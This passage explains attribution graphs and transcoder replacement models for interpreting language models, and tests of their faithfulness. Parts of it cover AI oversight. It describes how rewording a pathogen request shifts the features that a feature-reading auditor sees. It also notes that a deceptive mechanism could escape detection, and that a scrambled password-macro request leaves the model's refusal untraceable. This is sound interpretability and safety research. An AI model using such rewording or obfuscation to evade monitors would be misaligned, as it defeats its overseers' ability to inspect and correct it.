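The researchers build the full replacement model by substituting ŷ(ℓ) for each MLP's output, then run it on a prompt. Attention still calculates its patterns from the vectors it receives. A small error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up. The largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

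For a closer match, they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output, every attention pattern (how much each token draws from the others) and every normalisation denominator. These denominators are the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep their size under control.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. At every layer and token, add back the error y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) as a constant.
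3. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

All the activations and outputs now match the original exactly, because ŷ(ℓ) plus the error is y(ℓ) by definition. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, with the error terms supplying everything the MLPs had computed.

With the attention pattern frozen, attention just multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and adds them up, and the only nonlinear step left in the calculation is each feature's own threshold. But the result describes the model only on this prompt. *Circuit Tracing* compares it to an approximation of a curve that matches the curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The straight line that LIME fits has the same limitation.

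### From local model to attribution graph

The attribution graph for a prompt comes from its local replacement model and has four types of node:

- Token nodes stand for the vectors with which the prompt's tokens enter the model.
- Feature nodes stand for active features. A feature that is active at three tokens gets three nodes.
- Error nodes stand for the constants added back at each layer and token.
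- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. Hanna and colleagues include the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already has 95% of the probability.

An edge runs from a source s to a later node t. If s is a feature, the edge's weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much t's input rises when a(s) rises by 1. For two features at the same token with separate transcoders and no attention involved, w(s→t) is just the dot product dₛ · eₜ. In general, information can also pass through attention heads on the way, and a cross-layer feature can write to several layers before t. The formula then becomes

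w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) eₜ

The sum runs over the layers ℓ from the layer of s to the layer before t's. The decoder vector dₛ(ℓ) is what s writes to layer ℓ, and the matrix J(ℓ) combines all the routes from layer ℓ to t. At each layer, a route either stays at the same token or moves to another through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by its fixed weights and by the recorded attention between the two tokens.

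The software starts with eₜ and makes one backward pass through the frozen model, which gives J(ℓ) eₜ for every layer and token. It can then calculate all the edges into t with dot products, without listing the routes.

These edges add up to t's pre-activation, the value it has before its threshold. For a feature, this value is the dot product of eₜ with the vector at its layer and token. In the frozen model, that vector is a sum of contributions from token vectors, earlier features and error terms, some of which attention copied from other tokens. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products with its parts, so

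pre-activation of t = Σ A(s→t)

For example, a feature that promotes words starting with D might have these incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for the word "digital" | 6.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature for being inside an acronym | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature for ordinary lower-case text | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Token "Digital" | | | 0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
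| Total | | | 4.2 |

If the feature's threshold is 1, its activation is 4.2. Some transcoders also have constant terms, which the total must include. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same calculation to trace features in an image generator, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes both images and text.

Edges don't show how a node affected the attention patterns, because those are frozen. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

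### Cutting the graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. It first takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose an output has an edge of 3 from feature X and an edge of −1 from feature Y. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If X gets half of its input from a token and half from an error node, and Y gets all of its input from the same token, the token's influence on the output is

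0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

and the error node's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. For a whole graph, let M be the table of rescaled edges. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M covers paths with one step, M² covers paths with two steps, and so on. Because of the absolute values, a node that strongly suppresses the output counts as much as one that strongly promotes it.

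The software keeps the most influential nodes, stopping once they account for a chosen share of the total influence (80% by default). It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of their influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

A completeness score measures how much the graph still explains. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. Anything that pruning removed counts as an error. *Circuit Tracing* gives these results for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

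| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes with a loss of 0.04, while going from 55 nodes to 27 removes only 28 with a loss of 0.12. A person can take in 27 nodes fairly easily, but at that size over 40% of the weighted input is unexplained.

The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the output's influence that traces all the way back to tokens instead of error nodes. In the small example it is 0.625, while completeness is about 0.81 because it also counts the explained steps on a path that later runs into an error. On one prompt from a patent office, graphs with separate and cross-layer transcoders had similar completeness (0.78 and 0.80), but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61.

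Builders can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining this with pruning works best. They suggest training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a cross-layer transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers differently for each token. With 360 active features per token, this gave an average replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had a fixed allowance.

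For long prompts, even calculating the full graph can take too much memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* keeps the top 4,096 before pruning further.

### Labelling and grouping the features

After pruning, a graph is still a collection of numbered features. Its readers work out what the features mean in an interactive display, which Hanna and colleagues describe as four linked panes:

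- the whole graph, with a control for how much of it to show
- the selected node's strongest incoming and outgoing connections
- texts that activate the selected feature most, along with the output tokens it promotes and suppresses
- a smaller graph of the nodes that the user has chosen to keep

Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words. Many features in late layers are also easy to label because they promote particular output tokens. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and to label them a user may have to compare the texts that activate them, their effects on the output and their neighbours in the graph.

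Researchers' labels for features can be wrong. When the Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they could check their labels by running all 10,000 possible problems. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, although ordinary text had suggested it stood for any sum ending in 5. Most subjects have no complete list of cases to check a label against, so similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

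Users can combine features with similar roles into a supernode, which the display draws as a single box. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The user can group them if all that matters is that the word starts with D. The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the user wants to make. The Anthropic researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another way to cluster features and reduce the manual work.

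Grouping makes graphs much clearer, but gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Two people could draw different diagrams from the same pruned graph by keeping different nodes and grouping them differently. The completeness score doesn't measure what these choices leave out. The Anthropic researchers deliberately did not score their final diagrams, which often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

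### How the 18-layer model writes "DAG"

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't simply remember its acronym. It answers "DAG", which is a single token in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the token is "dag", since the model marks capitals with a separate token earlier on.)

The graph has three main paths to this answer, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group":

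1. At each of the three words, features recognise the word.
2. Attention heads carry this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.
3. Features at the last token promote each word's first letter in the right position. One supernode, "say D_", has six features that promote a D followed by something else. Another, "say _A", has a single feature that promotes an A in second place.
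4. Features labelled "say DA_" combine the first two letters.
5. "Say DAG" features receive input from all three paths and promote the output token "DAG".

The features that combine letters are in layer 13 or later, so the model assembles the answer near the end of its computation. The diagram also has a direct edge from each word to the output, which represents information that attention carries there without passing through another feature.

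Two other supernodes help explain why the model writes an acronym and why its output doesn't start with N. One responds to being inside an acronym, and the other to an N at the start of one. Both have positive edges to the output.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model has to skip it. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to, an effect the graph leaves out because its attention patterns are frozen. The graph therefore shows how the model puts D, A and G together, but not how it picks the three words they come from. When the researchers changed some of these features in the original model, later features mostly responded as the graph predicted.

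### Connections across all prompts

The acronym graph covers one prompt, but part of every edge between features is the same on all prompts. When a source feature s connects to a target feature t without attention, this part is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t's. Researchers can calculate it from the transcoder alone.

These fixed weights are hard to use directly because they link each feature to almost every later feature, including ones it is never active with. A large weight between two such features usually has no effect on the model. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. When the researchers ranked pairs higher if they were often active together, more of the top connections made sense. The drawback is that when one feature always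 suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their connection drops down the ranking.

The weights were much clearer when the researchers studied only features active on addition problems, and most connections between those features were easy to interpret. For example, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, and others for numbers ending in 7 and 8, feed into features for a sum ending in 5.

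### Circuit Tracer and Neuronpedia

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the open-source library Circuit Tracer in an Anthropic fellowship programme. Given a prompt, a language model and a set of pre-trained transcoders, it calculates the graph, prunes it and displays it. Users can then change feature activations to see the effect on the output. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made transcoders for several families of open models, including Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. A model with 2 billion parameters runs on a free online notebook.

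The website Neuronpedia lets users apply the same method without programming. They type in a prompt, explore the graph, save it and share a link. The site also suggests feature labels generated by a language model. Lindsey and colleagues report that users had already made more than 7,000 graphs there. In a later update, Neuronpedia (2026) added graphs that also trace how attention patterns arise.

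One of the library's examples is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the smallest Gemma 2 model, Hanna and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Anthropic had earlier found the same intermediate step in its own models. The replication suggests that such graphs are not limited to one company's models, though both groups used nearly the same method, so their results could have the same errors.

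Other groups have written their own software. The research organisation EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and the company Goodfire used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale and building graphs from them.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

All of this software could use neurons instead of transcoder features. The Anthropic researchers tried this, setting weak neuron activations to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder outperformed neurons on every measure they used. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) test neurons more fairly. They treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, keep only the 50 or so strongest in a layer, and train a single matrix to correct the layer's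 output.

On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this produced a replacement model whose output probabilities were closer to the original's than a transcoder version's were. The transcoder was still better at rebuilding the MLP's output vector, so some of what transcoders learn may have little effect on the model's answers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features were a minority, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for around half of all activations in late layers. Early layers had far fewer such features.

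Neurons can still be polysemantic. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mixed several concepts. Neurons also failed to capture very specific concepts. When the researchers looked for a unit that responds to a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature was most active on that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

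For late layers, strongly active neurons may be good enough, and using them avoids having to train a transcoder. Transcoders have a clearer advantage for early layers and fine distinctions. But features that matched no neuron also varied more between training runs, so their labels need more checking before anyone treats them as facts about the target model.

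## Testing whether a replacement model is faithful

An attribution graph is useful only if the language model performs the steps the graph shows. The local replacement model matches the language model exactly because its builders add every error back in, so the match is no evidence that the graph is faithful. Better tests run the replacement model without adding the errors back, or change something inside the language model and check whether the graph predicted the effect.

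### What Anthropic's figures measure

*Circuit Tracing* gives five figures for cross-layer transcoders that bear on faithfulness, and each compares different things.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token match | about 50% | Answers of the original and of the full replacement model, with no errors added back |
| Completeness | 0.80 | Explained and unexplained input to the nodes of one example graph |
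| Replacement score | 0.61 | Influence from tokens and from error nodes in the same graph |
| Rank correlation | 0.72 | One feature's influence on another in the graph, and the effect of removing it from the original model |
| Cosine similarity | about 0.8 | Changes in the two models one layer after the same intervention |

The 50% match is low partly because the researchers tested only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens. If the original gives one word a probability of 45% and another 40%, a small error in the replacement model can reverse their order. On ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain, the two models would presumably agree more often.

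Completeness and the replacement score describe the graph, not the original model. If a transcoder reproduced every MLP output perfectly, the graph would have no error nodes and both scores would be 1, even if the transcoder computed those outputs differently from the MLPs.

The rank correlation does compare the graph with the original model. For pairs of features, the researchers calculated how much one influences the other over all paths in the graph. They then removed the earlier feature from the original model and measured how the later one responded. A correlation of 0.72 means the graph is fairly good at telling strong connections from weak ones, but the sizes of the effects could still be wrong, since doubling every calculated effect would leave the ranking unchanged.

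The last figure is the most direct test of the replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared how the vectors one layer later moved. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the predicted and real movements. Even if the predicted movement had the best possible length, it would miss 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the real movement's squared length, which is close to the reported error of about 0.4.

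Errors compound further from the intervention: the predicted direction of change gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be wildly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the normalisation denominators are frozen and can't adjust when a vector grows. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate a more faithful replacement.

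The interventions in the paper's case studies are less strict tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed. A graph could pass such a test even if many of its individual edges were wrong.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work out the last digit and the rough size of the sum on separate paths. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. That fits the graph, because the tens digit stays the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support two separate paths, but not this explanation of which digits the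 model adds.

### Why a 98.7% match is not comparable

The 98.7% match mentioned in the first section comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studied Qwen-3 models as they extract facts about a user, update stored facts and answer questions from them. That figure was for the smallest of four models, and the lowest match among the four was 97.3%. These results can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 50% because the two tests differ too much.

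The Qwen-3 figures come from 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150. Every prompt ends in a fixed format that leaves few plausible next tokens. For example, the model has four options for handling a stored fact: add, update, delete or none. Anthropic excluded cases in which the original model was nearly certain, but the Qwen-3 test kept them.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the replacement model ran with its error terms. If it did, and attention was frozen, the two models would match almost perfectly by construction. The average divergence between their probabilities was only 0.0004 for the smallest model, which would be remarkably small if the MLPs in all 28 layers had been replaced without any correction. A fair comparison would test both kinds of transcoder on the same model and prompts, with no error terms added back.

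### Swapping Texas for California

The Dallas prompt from the previous section provides a clearer test of a single step. If the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, as the graph indicates, changing the state should change the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas feature and put a California one in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

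Sacramento does not appear in the prompt, and random damage to the model is very unlikely to produce it. The test therefore shows that something inside the model determines which state's capital it names, and that the features in the graph can control it. The answer also came from the original model, not the replacement. Šekrst and Geld point out that if the replacement model misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear, so the test is partly independent of the replacement model.

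It is only partly independent because the Texas and California features come from the transcoder. The original model may represent states in another form that happens to overlap with these features.

The swap also can't show that the model normally depends on the Texas step. Inserting a California feature may work much like adding the word "California" to the prompt, so the model could answer "Sacramento" even if it usually goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld raise this possibility about a different experiment, in which researchers edited a description of a model's internal state and steered the model with the difference. Suppressing Texas without inserting anything would better test whether the model depends on that step. If the model still answered "Austin", it would have to have another route to that answer, though a different answer wouldn't rule out a second route that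 normally contributes.

### Several steps rewritten as one

A replacement can match the output of every layer and still be wrong about how the layers work together. A network small enough to build by hand shows how this happens. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is +1 or −1, and it should output 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

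f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron that combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only when both pairs differ, so the network needs two steps.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network with enough pressure to use few features reproduces both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. It does this by becoming a lookup table. For example, one first-layer feature detects the combination a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. It writes the correct values of e and g to the first layer's output, and i = 1 directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder connects the inputs directly to i and omits the step from e and g to i.

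The match is perfect on every test input, so none of them can reveal the mistake, but an intervention can. If we take the same combination and set e to 0 between the two layers, i drops from 1 to 0 in the real network but stays at 1 according to the graph.

Training encourages this shortcut because a separate second-layer feature would add its own term to the sparsity penalty, whereas a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little increase in the penalty. Suppose every activation, the length of every decoder vector and the constant c in the penalty are all 1. Two features that each write to one layer add 2λ × tanh(1), or 1.52λ, to the penalty. One feature that writes to both layers has joined decoder vectors of length √2, so it adds λ × tanh(√2), or 0.89λ.

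Nobody knows the true steps in a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often has more than three times as many active features as the later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a matching way have similar numbers of active features in every layer. Shortcuts would produce this difference, but it could also arise if the cross-layer features were merging repeated copies of the same concept, which is their purpose.

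The Copenhagen example from the previous section is ambiguous in the same way, because *Circuit Tracing* does not establish whether the reinforcement missing from the cross-layer graph also occurs in the original model.

### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is another sign that a replacement model may not be faithful, though they call the evidence preliminary. Their main results concern transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, where they examined which features correspond to anything definite in the MLP.

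They compared Jacobians to find out how much the features that closely match a single neuron contribute to faithfulness. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Two layers can give the same output for an input and still have quite different Jacobians, just as two curves can cross at a point with different slopes.

In a late layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, using only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matched or beat the full transcoder.

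Retraining gave a similar picture. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that reappeared:

| Features in each transcoder | Reappeared in the second run | Of these, neuron-like |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Increasing the number of features from 32,000 to a million added only about 12,000 that reappeared, and the share that reappeared fell from roughly 30% to 2%. With one common training method, many of the features that matched no neuron had stayed close to their random starting values. With another method, most of the features in use had moved far from theirs, so this last result may be due more to the training method than to transcoders in general.

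Strong causal evidence also supports the neuron-like features in at least one case. Other researchers had traced addition in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

These results do not prove that the remaining features are spurious. A feature counted as reappearing only if both its encoder and its decoder closely matched those of a feature in the second run, so a slightly different mixture of the same neurons would not have counted. The Jacobian covers only very small changes, whereas the interventions that test a graph are large. Some mixtures also seem useful. When Gemma 3 translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine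 two to four neurons and respond only to red.

If an explanation depends on a feature that matches no neuron and disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, it needs more support than a convincing label. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend looking more closely at the features that reappear after retraining and line up with the original layer's computation.

### How features change when the wording changes

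If a replacement captures the way a model handles a request, a harmless change of wording should leave most of the important features in place. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small language models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either set. These are some of the averages over all layers:

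| Model and type of replacement | One synonym | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means that about 5 did. In the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, only about 2 remained after rephrasing. Neither type of replacement was consistently more stable than the other.

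The paper illustrates the danger with a safety auditor who reads features instead of text. When a request is about growing a pathogen, the most active features relate to biological cultures. After a small rewording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through.

Overlap on its own doesn't measure faithfulness. A useless replacement that always activated the same 20 features would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also put a limit on how far the replacement's output can be from the original's. For a transcoder T, the limit δ has to satisfy

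|MLP(h)ᵢ − T(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every position i in the output and every vector h in a region R. The region contains the vectors that the reworded prompts produce at that layer, and everything between them. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between a vector and its reconstruction.

Two programs bound the smallest possible δ. One searches for bad cases and finds a vector with a certain error, so δ can't be smaller than that error. The other, called a verifier, proves that no vector in the region has an error above some higher value. In GPT-2, both values rose in later layers, so the replacements there do get worse, and the rise isn't just a result of the verifier being too cautious.

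For the autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved a δ below 1. Rewording a prompt changes the model's own vectors by similar amounts. When the error is as large as the effect being studied, it is hard to interpret the results with confidence.

Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 to keep its error low over the whole region instead of at single points. This cut the proven limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

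The replacement may not be the cause of that. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym changes, and when the model's computation changes, a faithful set of features should change too. In the other 79% of cases the prediction stayed the same, but the computation behind it may still have changed. The overlap figures therefore combine the model's fragility with the replacement's, so they can't be read as a failure rate for replacements. In either case, a feature that disappears when someone uses a synonym is an unreliable warning sign for an auditor.

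Each proven limit also applies to only one layer. To combine the limits into a guarantee for a whole model, each layer's region would have to contain everything the previous layer can output, and in the GPT-2 example the regions are still several times too small. Even a whole-model guarantee would only limit how far the replacement's outputs differ from the original's, and wouldn't show that both models produce them in the same way.

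### A replacement whose losses are visible

When a replacement's vectors point in slightly the wrong direction, the resulting loss is hard to picture in a language model but visible in an image generator's output. *DifFRACT* trained transcoders for FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. In each of 16 layers, one MLP processes the image and another processes the text. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 at once, added no errors back and let attention run normally, so the test resembles the one in which Anthropic's replacement matched half of the tokens.

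The test used 512 prompts and compared the compressed form of each image, just before the model decodes it into pixels. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.78. In the sample pictures, the replacement kept the composition, object positions, rough outlines and style, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. A graph built from these transcoders may therefore explain the layout of an image reasonably well, such as why there is a cat on the couch, but explain fine detail poorly, such as why the cat's fur looks the way it does.

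The figure makes the replacement look somewhat better than it is, since 41 other blocks of the model ran unchanged and may have repaired some of the damage. The graphs are also far from complete. In a typical pruned graph, earlier features account for 46% of the input to features that respond to parts of the image, and error nodes account for 30%.

Interventions gave the graphs better support. According to the graphs, text features supply 89.9% of the influence on image features in the first step but only 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" should therefore remove the cat only if it is done early. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none of 36. The people who labelled the images didn't know which intervention each image had received.

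Attribution graphs had less of an advantage over a simpler way to choose features. The model tends to draw a stop sign in red even if the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red areas together with three others. When those three came from the attribution graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour. When they were the three most often active together with the red feature, 76.7% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, using the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

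The colour experiments multiplied the chosen activations by −80. These activations are never negative in normal operation, so the experiments put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Such an intervention shows that a feature can influence the picture, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does.

### Whether finding nothing in the proxy clears the target

Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the question of what evidence would show that a mechanism in a proxy also exists in the target. They are most worried about negative findings. For example, if researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism that makes a language model deceive its users and find none, it is unclear whether they can declare the language model safe.

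Failing to find a mechanism in the replacement doesn't show that the language model lacks it, because the two may produce the same outputs in different ways. The mechanism may also lie in the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, or researchers may overlook its features because their labels sound harmless. Researchers can test a positive finding by changing the feature, as they did with the Texas feature, but a negative finding leaves them with no feature to change.

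*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of Qwen-3 models, shows how hard it is to interpret a negative finding. In the smallest model, removing the ten most important features for extracting facts lowered the probability of the model's answer by only 0.004 more than removing ten random ones, which is no detectable effect. Yet the model still answered 34% of the questions about stored facts correctly, so it was presumably extracting some of them. A test that removes ten features would miss this if the small model spreads extraction over many features or does it largely through attention. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the same measure rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers removed 100 features instead of ten. The paper defines "no detectable signal" narrowly, as no detectable contribution within the MLP features it traced, which doesn't establish that the small model has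 no mechanism for extracting facts.

Barez and colleagues recommend the same kind of precision in safety reports. Researchers should state which part of the model they examined and with what tools. For example, they could report that they found no deception mechanism among the highest-scoring 10% of nodes and edges. This is a much weaker claim than saying no such mechanism exists, and it is far from a useful guarantee where the stakes are high.

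As a better test of the proxy itself, they propose causal abstraction. This approach treats the proxy as a simplified account of the target and checks whether the same internal swap has the same effect in both. Applied to the Dallas prompt, it could work like this:

1. Run both models on the Dallas prompt, and again on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.
2. In the proxy, take the values of the state features from the Oakland run, put them into the Dallas run and record the answer.
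3. In the target, do the same with the internal values that should correspond to those features.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and count how often the two models agree.

Every inserted value comes from a real run, so neither model receives anything as artificial as an activation multiplied by −80. The test would also detect the shortcut in the hand-built network. Inserting the values of e and f from an input where a equals b into a run where both pairs differ drops the real network's output to 0 but leaves the lookup table's at 1. Barez and colleagues suggest that developers could train proxies to agree with the target on such swaps, which ordinary transcoder training doesn't reward.

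Researchers still have to decide which values in the target correspond to which features in the proxy, and more than one answer may pass the test. Barez and colleagues give an example from networks that learned group operations, a type of calculation from abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of these networks in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. The networks were tiny compared with any language model, and all three teams had studied them closely.

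Causal abstraction is also less useful for showing that a model lacks a mechanism than for showing that it has one. The swaps involve only features that the proxy has, so a mechanism missing from the proxy can show up only when a prompt triggers it and the proxy disagrees with the original model. If a model deceives its users only in rare circumstances, thousands of ordinary prompts could produce no disagreement.

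## Where replacement models fail as language models grow

An attribution graph can be accurate and still leave out what the reader wanted to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on many kinds of prompt and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough personal judgement by the people who know the method best. The published case studies are all successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The failures have several causes, some of which get worse as models grow.

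### Attention that the graph takes for granted

Because the graphs freeze attention patterns, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. *Circuit Tracing* demonstrates this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects features for the earlier word "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next token. This shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, which is already obvious from reading the prompt.

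Researchers had already explained how very small transformers pick a word like "Sally" out of the prompt. An attention head called an induction head looks for a token whose predecessor matches the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, so the head attends to "Sally". For this prompt, the attribution graph explains less than the older methods did.

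The graph for a multiple-choice question has a larger gap. When the model is asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The Anthropic researchers searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features matter. They suspect that attention uses these features to find the right option, but describe much of this account as conjecture.

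Attention is hard to add to a graph because it depends on two tokens at once. Leaving out scaling, the score that decides how much token i draws from token j is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' vectors, and W_Q and W_K are tables of weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features s and t:

aₛ aₜ (W_Q dₛ) · (W_K dₜ)

Here a is a feature's activation and d is its decoder vector. In the Aunt Sally example, one large term would presumably pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 200 active features at each token, one head has 40,000 such terms for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also contribute to the same behavior, so the terms for any one head could be misleading.

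### Errors on unusual prompts

In another example from *Circuit Tracing*, someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals to disguise the request. The model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to what triggered it.

Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so a poor result on scrambled text is unsurprising. It is still a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts. The problem extends beyond such prompts. In their review of replications by several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important paths.

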